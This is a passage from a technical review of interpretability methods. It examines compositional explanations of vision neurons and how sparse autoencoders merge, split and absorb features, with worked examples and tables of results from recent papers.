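Some of the extra length is informative. Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A formula with three labels reaches 0.12 and one with ten reaches 0.17, which together show that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another neuron, with the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in several networks.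 In their illustration, the "NOT blue" clause had raised the overlap only from 0.15 to 0.16, so a clause can matter even if it adds little overlap. However, the test doesn't isolate this neuron, and other networks made the same mistake, so the training images are probably part of the cause.

But a clause can also raise the overlap without telling a reader much. Let *I* be the number of pixels in both masks and *U* the number in either. Adding a label with OR brings in *h* more pixels where the neuron is active and *m* where it is silent. The new overlap is (*I* + *h*)/(*U* + *m*), which is an improvement whenever

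$$\frac{h}{m}>\frac{I}{U}$$

The right-hand side is the current overlap. At the mean overlap of 0.059, a new label raises the score if it adds more than about 6 active pixels for every 100 silent ones, so the score rises even if the neuron is silent on 94% of the added pixels. AND NOT raises the score if it removes fewer than about 6 active pixels for every 100 silent ones.

That bar is low but not trivial. The neuron is active at 0.5% of all pixels, and at about eleven times that rate within the pixels of a label that passes. A common label is unlikely to pass by chance, but a rare label that appears in only a few images could, and searching over 1,105 labels makes such a match more likely.

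The sports-field formula ends with "AND (NOT railing)". This clause excludes the pixels that show the railing, which would improve the overlap if the neuron responds to the field and not to its surroundings. It does not mean that a railing switches the neuron off, as a reader might assume.

A formula can also be long because the vocabulary lacks the right label. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best three-label formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which the data set has no label. With such a label, the explanation would have one part instead of three. They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 88 of them to have a coherent meaning. In 28 of those 88, as with the rails, the labels shared a visual pattern but had no obvious connection in meaning. Another 50 had labels with related meanings, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse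 OR water tower", and the remaining ten had formulas of the form "X AND NOT Y". The other 40 neurons were polysemantic.

High overlap does not guarantee an informative formula either. Mu and Andreas show five-label formulas for four neurons from the sentence network. The neuron with by far the highest overlap, 0.586, is the one they call unclear. Most sentence pairs satisfy its formula, which requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. If a formula is true of every input, its overlap equals the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a neuron that is active on most inputs can get a high score from a formula that excludes almost no inputs.

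### Weaker activations

The effect is easiest to see in weak activations, which are much more common than strong ones. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, then searched for the best formula of up to three labels for each range. They estimated each formula's overlap from the sizes and positions of the masks and calculated it exactly only for promising formulas. This reduced the time per neuron from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

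For the weakest activations, the search kept returning the same few formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". In untrained networks, La Rosa and colleagues found such formulas for every activation range. They call these ranges unspecialised, because the search returns these default formulas when the activations follow no particular concept.

| Activation range in ResNet-18 | Mean overlap | Share of neurons with a default formula |
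|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the highest overlap are therefore the least informative. Comparing their overlap with the overlap in an untrained network over the same range would show how much comes from chance.

La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can raise overlap artificially. In their comparison, going from one label to three raised the mean overlap from 0.05 to 0.08, while precision rose only from 0.15 to 0.18 and recall from 0.14 to 0.15. They attribute the gain in overlap to the added length, but part of it may have come from formulas balancing precision and recall better. Overlap is low whenever either one is low, and both varied more across neurons when each neuron was described by a single label than when it was described by a formula.

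Looking beyond the strongest activations revealed new behaviour. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Counting all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using only the strongest activations. Both figures depend on people's judgement of which labels are related.

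### How often beam search misses the best formula

A low overlap could mean that the search failed to find a good formula or that none exists. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) separated these possibilities in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* with an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, up to a fixed length. They note that the best achievable overlap would approach 1 if length were unlimited, so they limit formulas to three labels.

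With 1,198 labels and three ways to join them (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion such formulas, counting different orders separately. Ordinary beam search scores about 54,000. The new algorithm calculates the highest and lowest overlap that each unfinished formula could reach. It discards a formula and all its extensions if the formula's highest possible overlap is below another's guaranteed minimum. To tighten these limits, it counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, since a pixel with one label can't satisfy an AND of two labels. The search took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search, while a beam search guided by the same estimates took two minutes.

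| Network | Neurons for which beam search missed the best formula | Mean overlap for these neurons, beam search | Mean overlap for these neurons, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Most of the misses involved different labels, often joined by AND or AND NOT, as in the white-water example. Beam search therefore makes combinations look rarer than they are. But the gains in overlap are tiny, and even the best formulas for these neurons leave most of the mismatch unexplained, so a better search alone won't fix it. The rest could come from the vocabulary, the three-label limit, the pixel-by-pixel connectives or neurons that follow no simple rule.

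In some of the misses, the two formulas had equal overlap and used the same labels, but connected them differently. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which none of the images show, so no image supports the first formula's suggestion that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. This is again the problem of missing contrast cases, which no search method can solve without new images.

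The vocabulary no longer has to be fixed in advance. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced human annotations with a segmentation model that marks the pixels for any list of concepts a user types in. If a formula seems to describe vertical rails, the user can add "vertical rails" and search again. In a test using the same labels as the human annotations, the model's masks did about as well as the human masks, with a mean overlap of 0.079 compared with 0.070 for the strongest activations. The test shows that the model can replace the annotators, but it did not measure how much a larger vocabulary would help.

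### A pattern language for text

Text expresses order more naturally, because words come in sequence. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for describing the latents of sparse autoencoders. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, but it can also match meanings. They developed it by examining thousands of features and adding an element whenever they found a recurring pattern the language couldn't express.

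| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | anything in a category | for colours, "red" or "blue" |
| Context | a pattern only within a certain subject | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | one pattern followed by another | a colour, then "and", then a colour |
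| Alternation | either of two patterns | "and" or "or" |
| Optional element | a pattern that may be absent | "a", perhaps a colour, then a flower |

The first three are primitives, which can stand alone, and the others modify or combine them. For example, a feature that responds to a politician's last name when it follows the person's title is written as `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. This pattern matches only when both parts appear in that order, so it is a conjunction with syntax. The sequence element covers parts that follow each other directly, but the language has no element for a distance such as "within ten letters".

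Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions in this language and in ordinary English for 100 latents per layer from three sets of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The same model then scored them. Overall, the patterns were about as accurate as the English descriptions. On some measures, including how reliably new text written from a description activated the feature, a statistical test confirmed that the patterns were at most slightly worse than the stronger English method.

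The patterns were also shorter and more repeatable. Boggust and colleagues measured repeatability by describing the same feature five times from different samples of its activating text and counting how often the descriptions were identical.

| Description method | Median length | Identical descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 characters | 33.6% |
| English, from whole excerpts with the active words marked | 139 characters | 0.0% |
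| English, from a list of words with their activations | 55 characters | 12.2% |

The three methods also used different numbers of top examples (10, 20 and 5, in the order of the table), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language. All three relied on strongly activating text, which can't show whether a feature would respond to one part of a pattern alone.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses this weakness by testing explanations on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, which exposes descriptions that are too broad. For example, if a feature responds to a time followed by "p.m.", a sentence with a time followed by "a.m." would rule out the description "times of day", while a random sentence probably would not. The paper combines this test with explanations that are built from separate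 components and revised step by step.

Identical descriptions can help researchers find latents that have the same function. For example, two latents from different layers both responded to the word "Advertisement", and only the pattern language described them identically. But many distinct latents can fit the same explanation, as McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. A short, consistent description may still omit what distinguishes one latent from another.

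#### More components in later layers

Boggust and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of components in its pattern. They described 1,000 latents per layer, and the average number of components increased from early to late layers. Single-primitive descriptions became less common, while sequences and alternations became more common. The primitives also became more abstract, with fewer lexemes and more fields. This agrees with other evidence that later layers represent more complex properties.

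But the count combines two kinds of complexity. A sequence adds a part that the feature requires, while an alternation adds another way to activate it. Some of the growth may therefore come from features that respond to more alternatives, not from features that need more parts together. For highly polysemantic features, the method can produce a long, incoherent list of alternatives, which would also raise the count. The trend also doesn't show that later features are harder to explain accurately, because the count measures the length of the descriptions, not their scores.

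#### Can people use the patterns?

Boggust and colleagues tested whether 24 AI experts understood the descriptions. Given a description, each expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Writing a good near miss requires knowing which details matter, so the task tests understanding of a combination better than asking whether a description fits the top examples.

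Participants did as well or better with the patterns than with the English descriptions on 9 of 12 features. For a feature that responded to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the English description took it to mean any time in the evening. English was clearly better on two features. The pattern for days of the week led many people to write just "Monday", but the feature responded more strongly to a day within a sentence. All 12 features had accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study tested how well people read a correct explanation and did not test how often a method would find one.

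### Several descriptions for one feature

Other researchers keep ordinary English but give each feature several descriptions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) links this development to the recognition that neurons can be polysemantic.

PRISM (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*) collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and has a language model describe what each group has in common. The feature probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are similar, and is probably polysemantic if they differ. Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions are by converting them into vectors and averaging the similarity of every pair.

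To score a description, they generate texts that fit it and compare how strongly the feature activates on these texts and on control texts. The score is the AU-ROC, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares PRISM with existing methods that write one description per feature.

| Features | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | One description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
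| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Picking the highest of five scores raises the result even if the descriptions are meaningless, so comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one is unfair. Kopf and colleagues provide a way to estimate this effect. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the descriptions scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five still scored 0.65. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above that, so at least some of its descriptions are informative. On average, however, they are no better than a single description.

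Kopf and colleagues looked at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model and found no consistent trend in polysemanticity. This is compatible with the growing number of components in semantic regexes, because a feature can need more components to describe without responding to more unrelated subjects. Three layers per model are also too few to rule out a gradual trend.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the descriptions instead of the texts. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations of a neuron's top examples, then breaks them into separate conditions. The system groups similar conditions, chooses one from each group, and revises it up to five times based on how well it predicts the neuron's activations. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of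 Llama 3.1 8B.

The number of meanings per neuron did not increase steadily with depth in this study either. In Llama, it was 5.05, 5.53, 4.70 and 4.48 in layers 5, 10, 20 and 31. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, it stayed between 2.2 and 2.5.

#### Why a list can break a conjunction

A list of separate descriptions works well for an OR, since any item on it is enough to activate the feature, but poorly for a conjunction. In the earlier set of 100 DNA sequences, motif A occurs in 25, motif B in 25, and both in 10, always within ten letters of each other. For these sequences, the table shows how much three explanations overlap with two features.

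| Explanation | Feature is "A or B" | Feature is "A and B within ten letters" |
|---|---|---|
| contains A | 25/40 = 0.63 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| a list: contains A; contains B | 40/40 = 1.00 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| contains both A and B | 10/40 = 0.25 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

Adding B to the list completes the explanation of the OR but makes the explanation of the conjunction worse, even though B is part of the conjunction's rule.

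PRISM can avoid this mistake because it divides the texts rather than the rule. If a feature requires A and B, every strongly activating text contains both, so the description of each group can mention both. NeuronScope is at greater risk. Its instructions tell a language model to keep a description whole if it has only one meaning, but also to produce independent conditions, and the model has to decide which case applies. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a draft explanation described a neuron that responds to incomplete or faulty code, especially where symbols such as "#" appear. The split version included a condition that mentioned only "#". Later revisions start from such fragments, though they can restore a missing part if doing so improves the score.

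Researchers can check a list by running the feature on inputs that each match only one item. The feature will activate on every one of these inputs if the items are alternatives, and on none of them if the items are parts of a conjunction.

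## Why sparse autoencoders merge and split combinations

An autoencoder's training could produce a latent that responds only when two motifs occur together, even if the network doesn't compute a conjunction, because the penalty that keeps few latents active favors latents that combine several parts. Such a latent is therefore weaker evidence of a conjunction than it seems.

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with 10 colours and 10 shapes that occur independently. Each colour and each shape has its own direction of length one, all at right angles to each other, and the activation for a red triangle is the red direction plus the triangle direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller version with three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder could have 20 latents, one for each colour and one for each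 shape, or 100 latents, one for each combination.

| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 20 | 100 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Loss with λ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The merged latent needs a strength of only √2 because that is the length of the red and triangle directions added together. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with the merged latent. Merging also helps a top-*k* autoencoder, because it frees one of the *k* active places for another latent.

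Merging uses more dictionary entries, but the loss doesn't depend on how many there are. If the objects also came in 10 sizes, separate latents would need 30 entries and fully merged ones 1,000. Only a large dictionary could have room for the merged latents. This fits the results in Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that such distortions get worse as dictionaries grow.

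The encoder can easily compute the merged latent as √2 · ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is the strength of red and *b* the strength of triangle. This is the AND neuron from earlier, scaled by √2. The autoencoder then computes a conjunction, although the network only added two directions. "Red triangle" would correctly describe the latent and get a perfect explanation score, but this would not show that the network has a feature for red triangles. A latent for "motif A and motif B" could mislead a biologist in the same way.

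### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call this merging "feature composition". A sparse autoencoder can also use fewer active features when one property implies another, as "comma" implies "punctuation mark", and this can make the general feature disappear.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. A small dictionary may have a latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each specific latent. Splitting can raise explanation scores because "commas" is an easy description to get right, even though the network may be using the general category.

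Feature absorption leaves the general latent in place, but the latent no longer responds to some of the cases it describes. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because another latent responded to that name instead. An accurate description would now be "female words AND NOT Lily", although nothing suggests that the language model treats Lily as an exception.

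*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption can lower the sparsity loss while reconstruction stays perfect. A simple case shows why. Let the activation for "Lily" be a female direction plus a Lily direction, again perpendicular and of length one. Suppose the Lily latent takes over a fraction δ of the female direction, so the general latent only has to supply 1 − δ. The sum of their strengths is

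$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The sum is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when δ is ½, and 1.41 when absorption is complete. It decreases continuously as δ increases, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. Other female names are unaffected, because the general latent still activates on them at full strength.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it probably duplicates something already there. On GPT-2 Small, latents tended to help if their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Some of the duplicating latents resembled several latents in the smaller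 dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Bussmann and colleagues, describing this work, report that only about a third of the latents were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

### Taking a merged latent apart

If a latent's direction is a sum of simpler directions, a second autoencoder may be able to recover them. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of another autoencoder instead of the network's activations. It decomposed one latent for "Einstein" into its own latents, called meta-latents, for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

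In the example with coloured shapes, the meta-SAE would receive 100 directions, and 20 meta-latents would be enough to rebuild all of them. Its training favours merging, as the first autoencoder's did, and with 100 meta-latents it could copy its inputs. A small dictionary prevents this copying, so how far a latent breaks down depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

The decomposition can also be incomplete. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so the latent must contain something else that distinguishes them. Even an exact decomposition would show only that the direction is a sum, not whether the network uses the parts separately.

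*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the two autoencoders together. The second learns to rebuild the first one's directions from a few meta-latents, and the first one's loss includes a penalty for directions that are easy to rebuild. This should make "red triangle" latents less common, but it would also penalize a real feature whose direction lies close to a sum of other features' directions.

### Dictionaries with general and specific levels

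Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\big\lVert x-\big(b+W_{1:m}f_{1:m}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

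where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes and $W_{1:m}f_{1:m}$ is the contribution of the first *m* latents. Sparsity comes from a limit on how many latents are active.

Suppose the first group has 20 latents. They can rebuild all 100 kinds of object if they represent the 10 colours and 10 shapes separately, but only 20 kinds exactly if they represent merged combinations. The first group therefore does better with separate latents, as long as the limit on active latents allows two at once. A general latent for female words also has to keep responding to "Lily", because the first group has to rebuild the input without the specific latent that comes later.

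Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which specific features occur only together with their general feature. In the standard autoencoder, the general latent turned off whenever a specific one was active, while in the Matryoshka version it stayed on. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka version also had less absorption and composition, but slightly worse reconstruction.

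They measure composition indirectly, using the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. "Red triangle" and "red square" share half their content, so their similarity is 0.5, while "red" and "triangle" have a similarity of 0. But two real features with related meanings could also have similar directions, and the measure would count them as merged.

Matryoshka training does not remove the problem. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that latents within one group can still be redundant or merged, and that different training runs produce different latents. They repeatedly retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. They kept only 197 latents in both of the last two rounds. The selection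 started from the most general group, so this does not mean that the rest were all unstable.

#### Tree SAE

A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds these links to the autoencoder by assigning latents to parents and letting a child be active only when its parent is. Training uses a reconstruction loss for each level and periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

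Earlier work identified parents afterwards, by looking for latents that are active whenever another one is. Cao and colleagues show that this test can pick out false parents. One latent for words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another was active on about 20% of all tokens, so it seemed to be the parent of almost every other latent. They therefore also require the directions of both parent and child latents to point towards the child concept, whose direction they find by training a simple classifier.

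With 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE found many more pairs that met both requirements than the other designs did. It reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka autoencoders and performed about as well on splitting and absorption, but slightly worse on composition. It also left many latents permanently inactive, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

Each latent in the tree has one parent. This suits commas, which are a kind of punctuation, but a red triangle is equally a kind of red thing and a kind of triangle, and its latent can have only one of these as a parent. The tree therefore represents hierarchies more naturally than conjunctions of independent parts.

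### PolySAE: a decoder that multiplies latents

The remedies so far keep the standard decoder, which adds up the active latents' directions. If a combination has a direction of its own that is not the sum of its parts, such a decoder needs an extra latent for it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use "Starbucks" as their example. A latent for "star" and one for "coffee" could both be active because a text happens to mention both, and their sum would not point specifically to the company. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder and adds products of latents to the decoder:

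$$\hat{x}=b+Az+\lambda_2B(z\otimes z)+\lambda_3\Gamma(z\otimes z\otimes z)$$

Here *z* holds the latents' strengths, and *z* ⊗ *z* lists the product of every pair. *A* contains a direction for each latent, *B* one for each pair and Γ one for each triple. The product of two strengths is zero unless both latents are active, so a pair's direction appears only when its two latents occur together. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

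Storing a separate direction for every combination of latents would be impractical. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, and a direction in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so the pairs alone would need about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE instead squares a small number of weighted sums of the latents, typically 64. Squaring "star + coffee" gives star² + 2 · star · coffee + coffee², which includes the product of the two latents without needing a separate parameter for it. Cubing the sums gives the triples. This adds about 690,000 parameters to the existing 25 million, or roughly 3%. But all 134 million pairs share 64 directions, so most cannot have an independent one.

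Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Reconstruction was about as good as before. When they used the single best latent to recognise categories such as a text's topic or language, the average F1 rose by about 8% overall, but unevenly. With top-*k* autoencoders, it rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 Small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma 2 2B. These are gains for individual latents, so they don't show that the product terms represent combinations.

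#### Is it more than co-occurrence?

Koromilas and colleagues compared the strength of each pair's product term with how often the two latents were active together in a million texts, and found a correlation of only 0.06. In an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation between the latents' covariance and their co-occurrence was 0.82.

The low correlation rules out the simplest alternative, that the product terms just record which latents often appear together. But random weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the low correlation is not evidence that the terms are meaningful. The comparison with 0.82 is also less informative than it looks, because covariance and co-occurrence are both calculated from the latents' joint activity.

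The content of the pairs is better evidence. About 292,000 pairs among the 10,000 most active latents had a noticeable product term. A language model rated 70,000 of these pairs on how well each matched the combined concept suggested by its two parts, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on how randomly chosen pairs would score, because a language model can find a plausible link between many pairs of words.

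In a third test, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents to GPT-2 Small's activations during text generation. Adding "Canada" and "oil" from PolySAE produced text that named the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding the same pair from an ordinary autoencoder produced text that named Trans Mountain. For 21 of 27 concepts, PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely than the ordinary autoencoder's did. This suggests that PolySAE learns better individual directions, but the test left out the product term, so it did not evaluate the directions for pairs.

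PolySAE removes only part of the incentive to merge features, because its product terms help only when a combination's representation differs from the sum of its parts. If "red triangle" is represented as just red plus triangle, the product term adds nothing, and using one merged latent is still sparser than using two separate ones.

### Do latents combine predictably?

If latents worked like a list of properties, adding a property to a description would activate more latents and leave the existing ones active. In August 2026, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with phrases such as "yellow shovel". They put each of 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five compatible adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

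Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. Autoencoders can pass this test, because they gave nearly the expected result on artificial data where the true features simply added up and the dictionary was large enough.

Absorption does not seem to explain the losses, since Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce it, lost latents at broadly similar rates. In absorption, a latent for "yellow shovel" could replace the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues also judged that interference between overlapping directions was unlikely to explain losses this large. About 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to their threshold on the noun instead of strongly suppressed, so some of the change from "on" to "off" reflects a small change in activation.

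Some losses may also be correct. A latent for "the word right after *a*" should switch off for a noun when an adjective comes between *a* and the noun. Inserting a word that shifts the noun's position but barely changes the meaning would show how common such losses are. The study covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but only adjectives and nouns. Top-*k* autoencoders could never pass the test, because each latent that switches on forces another one off.

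#### Adding up the effects on behaviour

Explaining a network's behaviour depends on whether the latents' effects are additive, even if the list of active latents is unstable. In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them from the activation, leaving everything else unchanged. They ran the rest of the network and recorded a behaviour, such as its preference for the correct verb form. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a model of the effects and 128 to test it.

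Their measure, the SAE additivity residual (SAR), is the share of the variation in behaviour that remains after fitting one separate effect per latent. For a pure AND of two latents that are each present half the time, the earlier decomposition around the mean gives a variance of 2/16 from the two separate effects and 1/16 from the interaction. SAR is therefore ⅓, so even a pure AND counts as two-thirds additive. An OR also has a SAR of ⅓, and an XOR has a SAR of 1.

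Many of the measured residuals were far below ⅓. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median was 0.022. Ma and colleagues found a median of 0.120 for random mixtures of the same 16 contributions with the same total. The autoencoder's latents had a lower residual than the random mixtures in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, so they seem to divide the activation in a way that makes effects easier to add.

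Including an effect for every pair improved the predictions in all 18 cases. The average rank correlation with the true order of the subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996, which leaves little for higher-order interactions to explain. The improvement was much larger in a test that added 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its answers to 1,400 exam questions, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. Separate effects alone left 64% of the variation in that test unexplained, and adding pair effects reduced this to 39%.

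A low SAR does not show that the latents are simple. If the autoencoder has merged two parts into one latent, their interaction no longer counts as an interaction between latents. Merging could therefore make a dictionary look more additive. The results also depend on the layer, since less computation remains after a later layer in which the effects could interact.

### Are there atomic features to find?

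These distortions matter most if the network has a set of basic features that a better autoencoder could find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that it does and derive what autoencoders should then learn. In their model, every activation is a sum of at most *K* of *M* basic directions, called atoms. They prove that no other dictionary satisfying their conditions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active entries per input than the atoms, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many.

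This result differs from the example at the start of the section, where a merged dictionary used one active latent instead of two, because the theorem requires the atoms' strengths to vary freely and the example fixed them at 1. Suppose red has a strength of 1 but triangle only ½. A merged latent can then only reconstruct both at their average strength, ¾, with a squared error of 0.125. With λ = 0.1, its total loss is 0.23, compared with 0.15 for two separate latents. Merging lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.28, or if the parts nearly always occur in the same proportion.

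Peng and colleagues make a similar point with an invented word, "sidewalktree". The word is convenient for someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, but describing a tree on its own would require a second word that cancels the sidewalk. They conclude that a dictionary of limited size should contain the most common atoms, and that larger dictionaries should keep them and add rarer ones.

They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with typically about 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method.

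The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will come back. The table shows the share of inputs that activate the latent best at detecting inputs beginning with "a".

| Dictionary size | begins with "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those cases instead of the general latent. In the largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, the general latent covered them again, but that dictionary could also use 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the one with 2,048. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip in the general latent's coverage disappeared. This suggests that an overly strict sparsity limit is the main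 cause of splitting, so a bigger dictionary alone may not fix it.

Stable latents are not necessarily atomic, either, because dictionaries of every size could learn the same merged latent if two parts nearly always occur together. Peng and colleagues also used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they analysed smaller ones, which assumes that those latents were atomic. They tested only the final vectors of embedding models, whereas most of the research above concerns the internal activations of models that generate text.

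#### The most active latents are the least clear

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for cases where latents and concepts don't match one to one. They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and argued that averages over all latents are misleading, because a few latents account for much of the activation. In dictionaries of thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active typically supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

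They had a language model describe each latent and use the description to rank three texts by how strongly the latent responds. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. For the quarter of latents with the largest share of the activation, the model was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small and absent in two of the seven designs, though it was clearer in top-*k* autoencoders. A lower score could mean that a latent is polysemantic or only that its single meaning is harder to put into words. On artificial data with known concepts, the latents with the largest share were also less likely to respond to only one concept, which supports the first explanation.

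The dominant latents were also more often duplicates. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call feature sharding, in which several latents add nearly the same direction but respond in different contexts. In one autoencoder, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common, yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one changed the model's predictions in much the same way. By analogy, a colour feature might split into several latents of the form "colour AND some context". Each would need a two-part description, although it adds only colour to the activation.

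### Is "red triangle" a mistake?

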